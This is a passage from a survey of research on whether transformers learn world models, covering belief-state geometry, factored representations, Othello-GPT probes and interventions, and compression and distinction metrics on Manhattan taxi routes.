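Now let $b$ be the probability of A just before any symbol. The next symbol is a 1 with probability $0.2 + 0.7b$, and the new value of $b$ is

$$b' = 0.2 + 0.6\,\frac{0.9\,b}{0.2 + 0.7b} \ \text{ after a 1,} \qquad b' = 0.2 + 0.6\,\frac{0.1\,b}{0.8 - 0.7b} \ \text{ after a 0.}$$

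These formulas use only $b$ and the new symbol. The probability of any continuation can therefore be computed by using $b$ to get the probability of the next symbol, updating $b$ with that symbol, and repeating. For example, after a single 1, the probability that the next two symbols are both 1 is $0.68 \times 0.72 \approx 0.49$. Two different pasts with the same $b$ give every continuation the same probability. The probability $b$, or the list of probabilities when there are more than two states, is called the belief state.

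Simpler summaries of the past lose something that matters:

| Symbols so far | Belief in A | Probability that the next symbol is a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| 0, 1 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| 1, 0 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| 0, 0 | 0.23 | 0.36 |

A network that only counted 1s would treat the two middle rows alike, and one that only remembered the last symbol would confuse the first row with the second. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) points out that a transformer generally can't infer the true hidden state exactly from the symbols it has seen, so researchers should look for the belief rather than the state itself.

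The possible beliefs form a fractal. A sequence that ends in 1 leaves $b$ between 0.52 and 0.77, and one that ends in 0 leaves it between 0.22 and 0.40. Each of these bands splits into two smaller ones according to the second-to-last symbol, and each of those splits again, without end. A network would be unlikely to produce this pattern by accident.

### A fractal in the residual stream

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for such a pattern inside trained transformers. Their main process, Mess3, has three hidden states. At each step, the state stays the same with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits its own letter, A, B or C, with probability 0.85 and each of the other two with probability 0.075. A belief is now three probabilities that add up to 1, which one can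 draw as a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. The possible beliefs form a fractal of nested triangular patterns.

They trained a four-layer transformer, with 64 activations per position, to predict the next letter. They then ran it on every possible sequence that fitted its ten-letter window, calculated the correct belief $b$ for each, and fitted a linear map from the final layer's activations $a$:

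$$b \approx W a + c$$

When they plotted the map's outputs in the triangle, they got a close copy of the fractal, which had appeared gradually during training.

Because the fitted map can draw on 64 numbers, it might produce a shape that isn't really there. So they fitted the map to 20 percent of the data and tested it on the other 80 percent, where the error was about the same as when they fitted it to everything. They also shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, so that the targets still formed the fractal but no longer belonged to the right inputs. The fitted map then sent every sequence to the middle of the triangle.

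This is good evidence that the network tracks the belief, but for Mess3 that is less surprising than the picture makes it seem. The probability that the next letter is A equals 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in the first state, and the other two letters depend on the other two states in the same way. The three output probabilities therefore determine the belief, so a network that predicts well must encode it. In Li and colleagues' terms, such a world model isn't emergent. It still took an experiment to show that the belief is a linear function of the activations, because the last layer turns activations into logarithms of probabilities, not the probabilities themselves.

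### Pasts that differ only later

Shai and colleagues' second process is a better test of whether a network keeps more information than it needs for the next prediction. The process repeatedly emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if exactly one of the first two was 1 and 0 otherwise. Once a predictor has identified where each group of three begins, the first bit doesn't help it predict the second, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the predictor needs the first bit, together with the second, to predict the third.

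An observer of this process can hold 36 distinct beliefs about its hidden state, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. Shai and colleagues measured the distance between the network's representations of each pair of beliefs. These distances agreed closely with the distances between the true beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is perfect agreement) and poorly with those between the next-bit predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$). So the network represented differences between beliefs even when they didn't affect its next output.

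However, a linear map could not recover these beliefs from the final layer or any other single layer. It needed the activations of all the layers joined together. This gives the map several times as many inputs, while there are only $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ sequences of ten bits. The paper describes controls for Mess3, but controls would matter more here. A comparison with an untrained network would be especially useful.

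Good prediction doesn't guarantee a linear read-out either. Rick Goldstein set a transformer's weights by hand so that it solves the three-bit process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The linear representation found in trained networks is therefore a result of training.

A recurrent network has to keep information about the distant future because it can't recover anything it drops from the list it carries forward. A transformer can look back at all its earlier positions, so it could in principle recompute a fact when it needs it. Shai and colleagues accept that the argument is much less obvious for transformers and offer it as a hypothesis that their results support.

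Rofin and colleagues used another artificial task to show that transformers can depend on computing information before it is needed. The first part of each sequence consists of random tokens. The second part repeats whichever tokens most often followed the token "A" in the first. Marking each token that comes right after an A therefore helps predict the second part but not the first. An ordinary two-layer transformer learned to mark these tokens. When the researchers blocked the training signal from later predictions to earlier positions, the network could no longer learn the task.

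### Using the beliefs and combining them

Shai and colleagues didn't test whether the network uses the belief. Emneby and colleagues chose the same Mess3 network for their interventions because the correct prediction for any belief can be calculated. For example, editing the activations to set the belief in the first state to 0.85 should make the network give the letter A a probability of 0.67. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) cites work from the same year by Balcells and colleagues, which found that open language models reconstruct this kind of belief geometry from the sequences in their input and use it causally.

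The exact rule for updating beliefs works through the symbols one at a time, but a transformer processes all positions in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) found in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* that attention heads carry out a partial, parallel version of the rule. By adapting the equations for perfect prediction to what attention can compute, they could predict details such as how much weight a head gives to each earlier position. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) reports that both transformers and recurrent networks learn beliefs, including for processes that the mathematics of quantum theory can describe with far fewer numbers than an ordinary hidden Markov model needs.

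Real data have many hidden causes at once, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of causes. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, ran five small processes side by side and merged their outputs into a single token from a vocabulary of 432. Nothing in the token showed that it had five parts. A belief about each process takes three numbers, so a belief about all the combinations varies in $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions, whereas five separate beliefs vary in $5 \times 2 = 10$. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the activations, and the beliefs about the five processes lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces.

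They then replaced some of the tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are genuine, so the five beliefs become linked and keeping them separate loses information. The networks still settled on about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With enough noise, they later expanded into more dimensions and predicted better. This looks like an inductive bias towards representing the world as separate parts, even when that makes predictions less accurate. It also counts against the view that gradient descent always mixes separate factors together, as it did in Kumar and colleagues' skull network. But the five processes really were separate before the noise was added, and most things people write about are much less cleanly divided.

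In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) used sequences closer to real language. While a language model wrote ordinary-looking documents, Jerpelea shifted its activations in one of eight unrelated directions at every token. The direction was the hidden state, which stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer on 400,000 of these documents and compared it with an ideal observer given the ring and the original model's exact probabilities.

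A linear read-out from the new network matched the observer's beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.49. It picked the correct direction 57.7 percent of the time, compared with 76.2 percent for the observer and 12.5 percent for blind guessing. But a second network, trained on text in which the state jumped to any of the other seven directions, reached an $R^2$ of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the fit therefore came from recognising the effect of each direction on the text, and only the remaining 0.08 can reflect knowledge of the ring. Jerpelea also found evidence for the ring by averaging the activations for each state and comparing 2,520 circular orders, of which the true one fitted best. The evidence is correlational, so it does not show whether the network's predictions depend on this arrangement.

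### Random walks with a fixed destination

In all these experiments the hidden state is an abstract label, but Brenner, Knösche and Scherf (2026) used a process with a recognisable geography. A walker on a square grid moves left, right, up or down and has to reach a given point after a fixed number of steps. The state of this world is the walker's position and the time, though the next step depends on less information than those two provide.

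Suppose the walker must end where it began, and is back at its starting point with either two or four steps remaining. In both cases, each direction has a probability of one quarter. But if the walker steps right, it must come straight back in the two-step case, while in the four-step case it does so only 44 percent of the time. A network that kept only the probabilities for the next step could not distinguish these two situations.

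The transformers distinguished them. In the first layer, an attention head gives nearly equal weight to every step so far, so it averages the steps' directions, with left opposite right and up opposite down. For a walker that has gone right four times and up twice, the average is 4/6 right and 2/6 up, which is its position divided by the number of steps. The head also averages a code for each step's place in the sequence, which records the time elapsed as roughly the logarithm of the number of steps.

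These three numbers accounted for 86 to 99 percent of the variation in the activations at that stage, after averaging over different routes to the same position at the same time. The head had thus discarded the order of the moves, which does not affect the future, and kept little besides the state of the world. Later layers converted the state into probabilities for the next step. The early representation was much the same in networks trained on a version with two possible destinations or a version with obstacles, even though those versions require different predictions.

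The position meets Li and colleagues' condition for an emergent world model, because the output probabilities don't determine it. However, it doesn't count as learned, because it is a linear function of the input, found by counting the moves in each direction. More interestingly, the network combines these counts into a map and uses it as an intermediate step in making its predictions. Brenner and colleagues didn't test whether the map still works for walks unlike those in the training data.

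They also trained 60 recurrent networks, which predicted about as well. Probes could read both the position and the time from these networks, but the networks mixed this information with much other variation instead of isolating it in an early stage.

Training on prediction therefore rewards a model for distinguishing two pasts only if the distinction changes the probability of something that comes later, even several steps later. Suppose that state B in the first example is really two states, B1 and B2, which emit 1s equally often and lead back to A equally often. No sequence of symbols, however long, contains evidence about which one the process is in, so a model can predict perfectly without separating them. Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden Markov models can produce the same sequences. For rule-based worlds with a finite number of states, predicting exactly what may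 come next amounts to recovering the minimal automaton behind the sequences. This result comes up again below, in the discussion of taxi routes through Manhattan.

A label or reward may depend on only one of two hidden variables, but a next-token predictor has to track both if both affect the sequence.

### When the simplest solution is the true one

Perfect prediction determines what information a network needs but not the form in which it stores it. Zhang, Chen and Chen's theorem concerns the form. Complexity is again the largest number of bits that a function has to multiply together. The network computes a representation $\Phi$ of its input $x$ and then a separate read-out $g_i$ for each of $n$ tasks $h_i$. Among all the solutions that perform every task perfectly, the theorem assumes that it finds the one with the lowest average complexity:

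$$\min_{\Phi,\,g}\ \frac{1}{n}\Big(\deg(\Phi) + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\deg(g_i)\Big) \quad \text{with } g_i(\Phi(x)) = h_i(x) \text{ for every task}$$

If the hidden state is two bits, $z_1$ and $z_2$, each equal to 1 or −1, a network could represent them directly, or it could represent $w_1 = z_1$ and $w_2 = z_1 z_2$. The second code contains the same information, because $z_2 = w_1 w_2$. A typical task drawn at random from all functions of the two bits involves both bits and their product, so it has complexity 2 in either code. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that when all tasks are equally likely, every representation that keeps the information has the same average complexity, so a preference for simplicity doesn't favour the true one.

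Now suppose that a tenth of the tasks involve only the separate bits, such as computing $3z_1 + 2z_2$. These have complexity 1 in the true code but 2 in the other, where $z_2$ has become a product. With very many tasks, the complexity of computing the representation adds almost nothing to the average per task, which is 1.9 for the true code and 2 for the other. The theorem extends this to any number of bits. If the tasks are weighted even slightly towards simple functions of the true hidden bits, then as their number grows without limit, the representation with the lowest average complexity consists of exactly those bits, possibly in a different order or with their signs reversed. This result is more exact than the theorem for labels in the section on image classifiers, which recovers the hidden variables only up to a fixed matrix.

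The theorem also shows why such a representation would be useful. Zhang and colleagues consider training data that leave out many combinations of the hidden bits. For some tasks that are much simpler in terms of those bits, a network that has recovered them still answers correctly on every missing combination, while the simplest direct mapping from input to answer fails. Marcus thought ordinary networks couldn't extrapolate this way, but here the extrapolation depends on the network first recovering the right bits.

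Several of the assumptions are far from real training. The input must determine all the hidden bits, which isn't true even of the two-state process above, because the observer never becomes certain of the state. Every combination of bits must be possible, and the number of tasks must be unlimited. Some tasks must also depend almost directly on the hidden bits, as the sum above does. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this last requirement is often unnecessary, but their proof needs it. One can regard next-token prediction as a vast number of tasks, one for each kind of context, but the text determines which tasks occur, and nobody knows whether they are weighted toward such direct ones.

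The hardest assumption to satisfy seems to be that the network minimises this measure of complexity. Zhang and colleagues prove that if a network's building blocks make different functions simple, it may learn a scrambled version of the hidden bits. In their experiments, standard small networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, could fit a curve such as a cubic but were inaccurate outside the range of the training data. Replacing half of these units with ones that square their input or leave it unchanged improved the extrapolation considerably. The same change helped a transformer predict the paths of thrown and colliding balls at speeds and sizes it hadn't seen, although both versions of the transformer had almost no error on the training data.

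The theorem therefore helps explain how prediction could lead a network to represent the true variables, but it is a weaker reason to expect that any given network will do so. It suggests a test on artificial data: if someone trained the same network on several sets of tasks, each with a smaller share of simple tasks than the last, its representation should match the true variables less and less closely, even if it still solved every task.

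## A network trained on Othello moves

Othello, like chess, has a board and exact rules. Researchers can generate millions of games by choosing legal moves at random, so they know the best possible prediction at every move. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on a 64-square board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A player who can't trap anything misses a turn, and whoever has more discs at the end wins.

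The record of a game lists only the squares where the players put their discs, such as "E3 D3 C5" (the letter is the row and the number is the column). In this game, D4 starts with a black disc. White's move to D3 traps it and turns it white, and Black's move to C5 traps it along a diagonal and turns it black again. The record includes neither D4 nor the players' colours. As *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out, whether a move is legal depends on the discs across the whole board, so the last move alone helps little in predicting the next.

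### Predicting legal moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received each move as one of 60 tokens, with no information about the rules or which squares are neighbours. In new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent before training. A second copy, trained on championship games, made illegal predictions 5.17 percent of the time. The championship dataset was much smaller, with about 140,000 games including those kept for testing.

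To check whether the network had memorised its games, the researchers trained another copy without any game that opens with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Still, only 0.02 percent of its predictions were illegal moves. This rules out recall of whole sequences, but some of the test boards may have appeared in its training games, because different sequences can lead to the same board.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares Othello-GPT to a crow that sits outside a window and hears players call their moves but can't see the board. After many games, the crow starts calling out legal moves, and someone finds two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches the game in progress. The seeds suggest the crow is keeping track of the board. The evidence would be stronger if someone swapped one seed for the other kind and the crow's next call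 changed to match.

### Reading the board and changing it

To test whether the network represents the board, Li and colleagues first trained a probe for each square to predict from the activations whether the square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error of at least 20.4 percent at every layer, not much below the 26.7 percent or more on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes had an error as low as 1.7 percent on the trained network but about 25 percent on the untrained one, so a nonlinear probe can't easily compute the board from whatever traces of the moves a random network preserves.

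Mitchell recalls in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that she was unimpressed at the time. The activations might contain only a compressed list of the moves, and a powerful enough probe could itself compute the board from that list. The comparison with the untrained network doesn't fully rule this out, because training could have put the list into a form that the probe can use more easily.

The interventions are harder to explain away. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations step by step until the probe's output showed a board on which one disc had changed colour, then let the network continue. In the game above, after E3 and D3, Black can play C4 because the move traps the white disc on D4. If D4 were black, C4 would be illegal, but D2 and D6 would become legal. If the network uses the board that the probe decodes, its predictions should change in the same way.

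They did this for 1,000 boards that can occur in a game and 1,000 that can't. For each one, they took as many of the network's top predictions as the altered board had legal moves, and counted as errors the illegal moves included and the legal ones missed. The intervention reduced the average number of errors per board from 2.68 to 0.12 on the possible boards and from 2.59 to 0.06 on the impossible ones. The impossible boards matter most because the network can't have learned what to play on them from any game in its training data.

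### One square over two turns

Neel Nanda explained the odd failure of linear probes in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, the write-up of a weekend project. Some of the network's units responded on every other move, which suggested that it stores whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether the disc is black or white.

In the example game, E5 holds a black disc throughout. Suppose one activation, $z$, is 1 if the disc on E5 belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and another, $p$, is 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The table shows $z$ and $p$ for the black disc and what they would be if the disc were white.

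| Disc on E5 | After E3, White to move | After D3, Black to move |
|---|---|---|
| Black | $z=-1,\ p=-1$ | $z=1,\ p=1$ |
| White | $z=1,\ p=-1$ | $z=-1,\ p=1$ |

A linear probe for "black" computes a score $wz + vp + c$. Over the two turns, the black disc scores $c-w-v$ and $c+w+v$, and the white disc scores $c+w-v$ and $c-w+v$. Both pairs average $c$, so no choice of weights can give the black disc the higher score on both turns. The colour is the product $zp$, which a nonlinear probe can compute, and Nanda suspects that the earlier probes did this. A linear probe trained only on Black's turns, or only on White's, was almost perfect.

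Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6 percent accuracy, compared with 75 percent for "black", "white" and "empty". Interventions also became simpler, and adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations at every layer cut the errors after a colour change from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the direction for "empty", which erases a disc, cut them from 2.73 to 0.02.

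Before the linear result, according to Nanda, Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, had predicted that the nonlinear probe was doing extra computation on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, an author of both papers, had thought the representation was nonlinear. The result made Mitchell reconsider. She and some collaborators tried to disprove it and failed.

Othello-GPT therefore has a world model in the sense used here. The ownership of a disc isn't a linear function of the moves, the output doesn't determine the board because different boards can allow the same moves, and changing the network's internal board changes its predictions. These findings concern the map grade. Most of the later dispute is about the separate question of how the network produces the map.

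### A bag of heuristics

The simplest way to track an Othello board is to look along the eight directions from each new disc and turn over the discs it traps. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), Jennifer Lin, Jack Schonbrun and colleagues looked for signs of this single rule in the network and found many small rules instead. One of them applies when a player has just moved to A4, at the edge of the board, and both B4 and C4 are occupied. The network then shifts its representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs", meaning that they belong to the player who just moved.

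This is usually right, because a disc on A4 often traps the discs below it. But the move may have trapped discs in another direction, and B4 or C4 may not have changed color. When the rule is wrong, later layers usually correct it. The network's representation of many squares switches between "mine" and "yours" from layer to layer, as one would expect if the network adds up many unreliable clues.

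The post also describes how the network gets from the board to legal moves. A move to an empty square is legal when a line of the opponent's discs runs from that square to one of the player's own discs, and the board has 1,036 possible patterns of this kind. In layers 4 to 6, the researchers found units that respond almost exactly when one of a few patterns is present, all of which make the same move legal. These units covered about three quarters of the patterns. Other units track little more than how many moves the players have made, which helps because corners are rarely legal early in a game. The researchers call this an interim report and can't rule out that the network also has one compact algorithm, though their best guess is that it doesn't.

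Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search. For every unit, they fitted a short decision tree that predicts the unit's activation from facts such as "C0 is empty and D1 is theirs". In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 percent of the variation for 913 of the 2,048 units. The network still predicted legal moves well when they replaced those units with the trees, but its performance fell sharply when they removed the units.

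They then silenced only the units for one pattern. Outside the central part of the board, the probability of the move fell below a hundredth of its original value in 7.7 percent of the positions where that pattern made the move legal, and in 0.76 percent of those where a different pattern did. The network evidently uses these rules, but in most positions something else kept the probability from falling that far. Singh and colleagues also cite a study by Maar that found circuits that carry changes of ownership from move to move and don't work by local rules of this kind.

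The network may not always need the complete board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30 on, it often had the right set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where a probe could read every square correctly. Late in the game few squares are empty and most of those are legal, so a shortcut may be enough. But the network seems to use the board as well as a shortcut, because editing its internal board in late positions still changed its predictions, cutting the errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

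The network is also least reliable in late positions. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises as the game goes on, reaching 7.1 percent by move 58. The 0.01 percent error rate counts only the top prediction. Linear probes could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, and could tell whether an illegal move was on an occupied square, trapped nothing, or would have been legal for the other player. Cao and colleagues leave open whether the network uses this information.

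### What Mitchell concludes from the rules

Mitchell accepts that the board inside Othello-GPT is causal. But a world model in her sense must also be abstract, and people must be able to use it to answer questions without much work. She compares the bag of heuristics to Ptolemy's epicycles, the circles upon circles that ancient astronomers added to make their predictions fit. An orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, is more coherent. Rules about individual squares such as A4 and B4 give mostly accurate predictions, but they wouldn't help anyone play on a 10-by-10 board, which a person who knows Othello could do at once.

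She suspects that people form abstract models because their memory and speed are limited. A network with 25 million weights can store thousands of special cases, so it has less need to learn the general rule. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues similarly worried that Othello-GPT may be too large for its task to be a good guide to language models.

### Can many local rules be one procedure?

Several commenters on the post replied that a transformer could hardly do the job any other way. An ordinary program gets the board after move 40 by updating the board after move 39, which it got from the board after move 38, and so on. A transformer processes all moves in parallel, and each layer can use results for previous moves only from earlier layers. If the finished board appears at layer 5, the network can't compute the board after move 40 from the finished board after move 39, because both appear at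 the same layer. A chain of up to 60 updates doesn't fit into eight layers, so the network has to work with partly finished boards.

Another reader pointed out that even a tidy program looks like many local checks when it runs. For example, two nested loops that test every square for legal moves become a long series of small comparisons. If a parallel machine made all of them at once, an observer without the source code might see no algorithm. On this view, the important question is whether a short description generates the whole list of rules.

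For legal moves, the description "for each square and each direction, look for a run of the opponent's discs that ends in one of your own" generates all 1,036 patterns. Any method of finding legal moves has to check these lines, so units that detect them aren't evidence against a world model. The reply is weaker for the first half of the network. The rule about A4 is sometimes false, and no short description of Othello would include it. However, rules that are only probably right may be the best a network can do with unfinished boards.

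Much of the disagreement is therefore about what "world model" should mean. If the network represents the board and uses that representation, it has a map, however it computes the board. To establish that the network has only a bag of heuristics, someone would have to show that its rules fail where a coherent procedure would not. They could, for example, use a list of the rules to predict on which unseen boards the network will make illegal moves. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues suggested studying the network's errors for this reason.

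A correct board is not enough to show that the network has learned the general rule. One could remove every training game in which a player traps discs along a particular diagonal from G1, train the network on the rest, and then test it on boards where only that diagonal makes G1 legal. If it predicted G1, it would have carried the rule over from other squares. If it failed there and nowhere else, it probably learned each line separately. This test would resemble Marcus's experiment with the binary digit that never varied. Mitchell's larger board is a less practical test, since Othello-GPT has no tokens for the extra squares and would need more training before it could play there.

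### Signs of shared structure

Later studies looked for something more general behind the separate directions and rules. A linear probe treats the board as 192 unrelated directions, three for each of the 64 squares. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a probe that has to build them out of common parts. It learns a list of numbers $r_s$ for each square and $f_c$ for each of the three labels ("mine", "yours" and "empty"), and turns the activations into a matrix $B$. The score for label $c$ on square $s$ is

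$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^{\top} B\, f_c$$

This probe also reached 99 percent accuracy, with 56,582 adjustable numbers instead of 98,304, and interventions based on it worked about as well as those based on linear probes. Most of the reduction in adjustable numbers doesn't require shared structure. Only the differences between a square's three scores matter, so two directions per square are enough, and that alone lowers the count to 65,536. When Lee and colleagues plotted the lists for the 64 squares, they could see the order of the rows and columns, although the network had never received information about which squares are adjacent.

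In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) studied networks that each learned two games. In one variant of Othello, only the two outermost trapped discs change colour. In another, trapped discs disappear, and a move is legal if it is next to one of the player's own discs. When a network was trained on standard Othello and a variant, a direction found by probing in one game also worked for editing the network's board in the other, nearly as well as the other game's own direction. This suggests that the network did not keep a separate board for each game.

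They also trained a network on standard Othello mixed with a copy of the game with scrambled tokens, so that the token for C5 might stand for H2. The directions for the two versions at first looked unrelated, with an average cosine of 0.03. A single rotation of all the directions at a given layer raised the average to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions rotated the same way. Rotating the activations partway through a standard game also made the network predict the right moves for the scrambled version, except at the last layer. The board representation is therefore abstract in the sense that it doesn't depend on particular tokens, and partly in the sense that it can serve different rules. But the network trained on 20 million games of each kind, so this doesn't show that it could adapt to new rules without more training.

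Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, from GPT-2 to Mistral and Qwen2.5. With the full set of random games, every model predicted illegal moves less than 0.1 percent of the time. With 20,000 games, the models that started from random weights had error rates between 24 and 38 percent. Earlier training on ordinary text didn't help and often increased the error rate. When the models trained on the full set had to produce two moves in a row, their error rate rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 percent, much more than two separate errors of 0.1 percent would add up to. The models may be worse at following a game when they choose the moves themselves.

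Yuan and Søgaard distrust probes, partly because probes don't show how a network arranges its information as a whole. They instead looked for a linear map from one network's activations to another's and measured how closely the mapped activations matched the second network's. Across seven pairs of networks, the cosine similarities were between 0.69 and 0.97. Yuan and Søgaard regard these results as stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes, and as a counterexample to Bender and Koller's claim that a system that learns only from symbols can't connect them to things.

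The alignment seems to me weaker evidence than the interventions.

The networks they aligned had each trained on only 20,000 games, so these still predicted illegal moves at least a quarter of the time on random games. Networks that haven't fully learned the rules can have similar representations of simpler things, such as the number of moves so far or which squares are occupied. A cosine of this kind also needs a baseline, because Chawla and colleagues got 0.68 from random directions.

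### Squares that don't affect the next move

Many discs on an Othello board make no difference to which moves are legal next. A network that only has to predict the next move could ignore these discs, yet probes can read them as well. Rofin and colleagues tested how much of this comes from pre-caching, where later predictions use the same activations, and how much comes from sharing, where the network uses the same weights at every position (both effects are mentioned in the section on chess). They trained a network on random games, then repeated the run with the same starting weights and the same order of games. They split every change to the weights into a pre-cached part, a shared part and a direct part, which comes from predicting the next move at the current position.

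For each square, they measured how far each part moved the network towards its final representation of that square. The direct part contributed to the representation of squares that affect the next move (a 95 percent interval of 2.85 to 12.38 on their scale), but its effect on the other squares was indistinguishable from zero (−4.69 to 2.74). The representation of those other squares came from the shared part (2.93 to 9.91) and, to a lesser extent, the pre-cached part (0.55 to 3.05).

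The network still represents these squares less well than the squares that affect the next move. Probes read them less accurately, and the gap grows in the deeper layers. Two boards that differ only in these squares allow the same next moves, so the network is most likely to confuse such boards. Rofin and colleagues offer this as an explanation for the weaknesses that Othello networks show on the compression and distinction metrics and the inductive bias probe, which are described below.

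## A network trained on taxi routes through Manhattan

Most of the evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board came from its activations. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead judged networks mainly by the sequences they accept. Their main domain is the street map of Manhattan, so anyone can compare what a network seems to have learned with the real streets.

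### Turn-by-turn directions

The map of Manhattan is a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. A street here runs from one intersection to the next in one direction and has one of eight compass labels. No two streets leaving the same intersection share a label. A training sequence gives the origin, the destination, a list of moves such as "N NW NE E" and an end marker, but doesn't name the intersections along the way. The state of this world is the current intersection and the destination.

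Vafa and colleagues trained separate transformers on three sets of routes. The first contains 2.9 million shortest paths between the endpoints of real taxi rides. The second contains 31 million "noisy" shortest paths, computed after adding random traffic delays to the streets. The third contains 91 million random walks. Each walk takes a random exit at every intersection, and its destination is wherever it ends.

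Given new pairs of origins and destinations, the networks produced valid routes 96 to 99 percent of the time. For the network trained on shortest paths, 97 percent of the routes were the shortest possible. In all three networks, the top prediction for the next move was legal almost 100 percent of the time, and linear probes identified the current intersection with 91 to 99 percent accuracy.

### Why legal moves are an easy test

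Vafa and colleagues use a stacking game to show that a program can score high on legal moves without tracking the state of the game. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until every column is full. The state is the number of discs in each column, and a move is legal unless the column is full. A program that ignores the board and always gives each column a probability of 1/7 still almost always picks a legal move. No column is full in a fraction $(1000/1001)^7 \approx 0.993$ of all possible boards, so the program's guess is certain to be legal on more than 99 percent of them.

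Perfect prediction would be different. Street maps and board games are both deterministic finite automata, which have a finite number of states and a fixed rule for which tokens are legal in each state and where each one leads. Let $L^W(q)$ be the set of all legal continuations from state $q$, and $L^m(s)$ the set of continuations that the network accepts after a sequence $s$, meaning that it gives every token in them a positive probability. The network recovers the automaton if

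$$L^m(s) = L^W(q)$$

for every state $q$ and every sequence $s$ that leads to it. Vafa and colleagues prove that this holds exactly when, after every legal sequence, the tokens with positive probability are the legal ones and no others. A legal continuation is just a chain of legal steps, so a network that is right about every step is right about every chain.

The equivalence fails when prediction is only nearly exact, because the few errors may occur in exactly the cases that depend on the state. In the stacking game, two very different boards can allow the same moves for hundreds of turns, until a column fills up on one of them. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, any two states of the smallest possible automaton have at least one continuation that is legal from one but not the other. That continuation may be long, so a test of single moves can miss the difference. The usual score is an even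 weaker test, since it checks only the network's top prediction and not whether the network accepts the other legal moves.

### Compression and distinction

The two metrics therefore use longer continuations. Suppose one taxi goes east and then north, another goes north and then east, and both reach the same corner with the same destination. The same continuations are then legal for both. To measure compression, Vafa and colleagues sample 30 continuations from the network after the first route. A pair of routes passes if the network gives every token in those continuations a probability of at least 1 percent after the second route. The compression score is the share of pairs that pass.

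In the distinction test, the two routes end in different states. For example, a taxi might be able to go north twice from one corner, but run into a park on the second move north from the other. The continuation "north, north" therefore distinguishes the two states. Distinction recall is the share of such continuations that the network accepts after the route where they are possible and rejects after the other. Distinction precision is the share of differences in the network's behaviour after the two routes that match a real difference between the states.

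| Network | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Taxi, noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Taxi, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The Othello networks come from the original Othello-GPT study. The version trained on random games scores almost perfectly, which is consistent with probes finding the board in its activations. The version trained on championship games almost never treats two openings alike when they lead to the same board. When Vafa and colleagues randomly replaced 10 percent of its moves with other legal moves, 5 percent of its games stayed legal to the end, compared with 97 percent for the version trained on random games.

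"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" also tested eight large language models from 2023 and 2024 on logic puzzles. Three people sit in three seats, and the state is the set of seating arrangements that the statements so far allow. "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" leaves the same arrangement as "A is in seat 1 and C is in seat 3", so the same further statements are possible after both. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but its compression score was 0.21 and its distinction recall was 0.56. The best compression score was 0.53, for Qwen 1.5 110B, and no model's recall exceeded 0.57. The models had to judge in words whether a statement was possible, so a low score may partly reflect errors in reasoning rather than a missing representation of the seats.

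The scores depend on the 1 percent threshold. Lowering it to 0.01 percent raises compression for the network trained on random walks from about 0.5 to 0.79, while distinction recall stays at 0.97. At 0.0001 percent, compression reaches 0.99 but recall falls to 0.11. Vafa and colleagues correctly conclude that no threshold makes any of the taxi networks look like the true map, but the random-walk network comes a good deal closer at 0.01 percent than at 1 percent.

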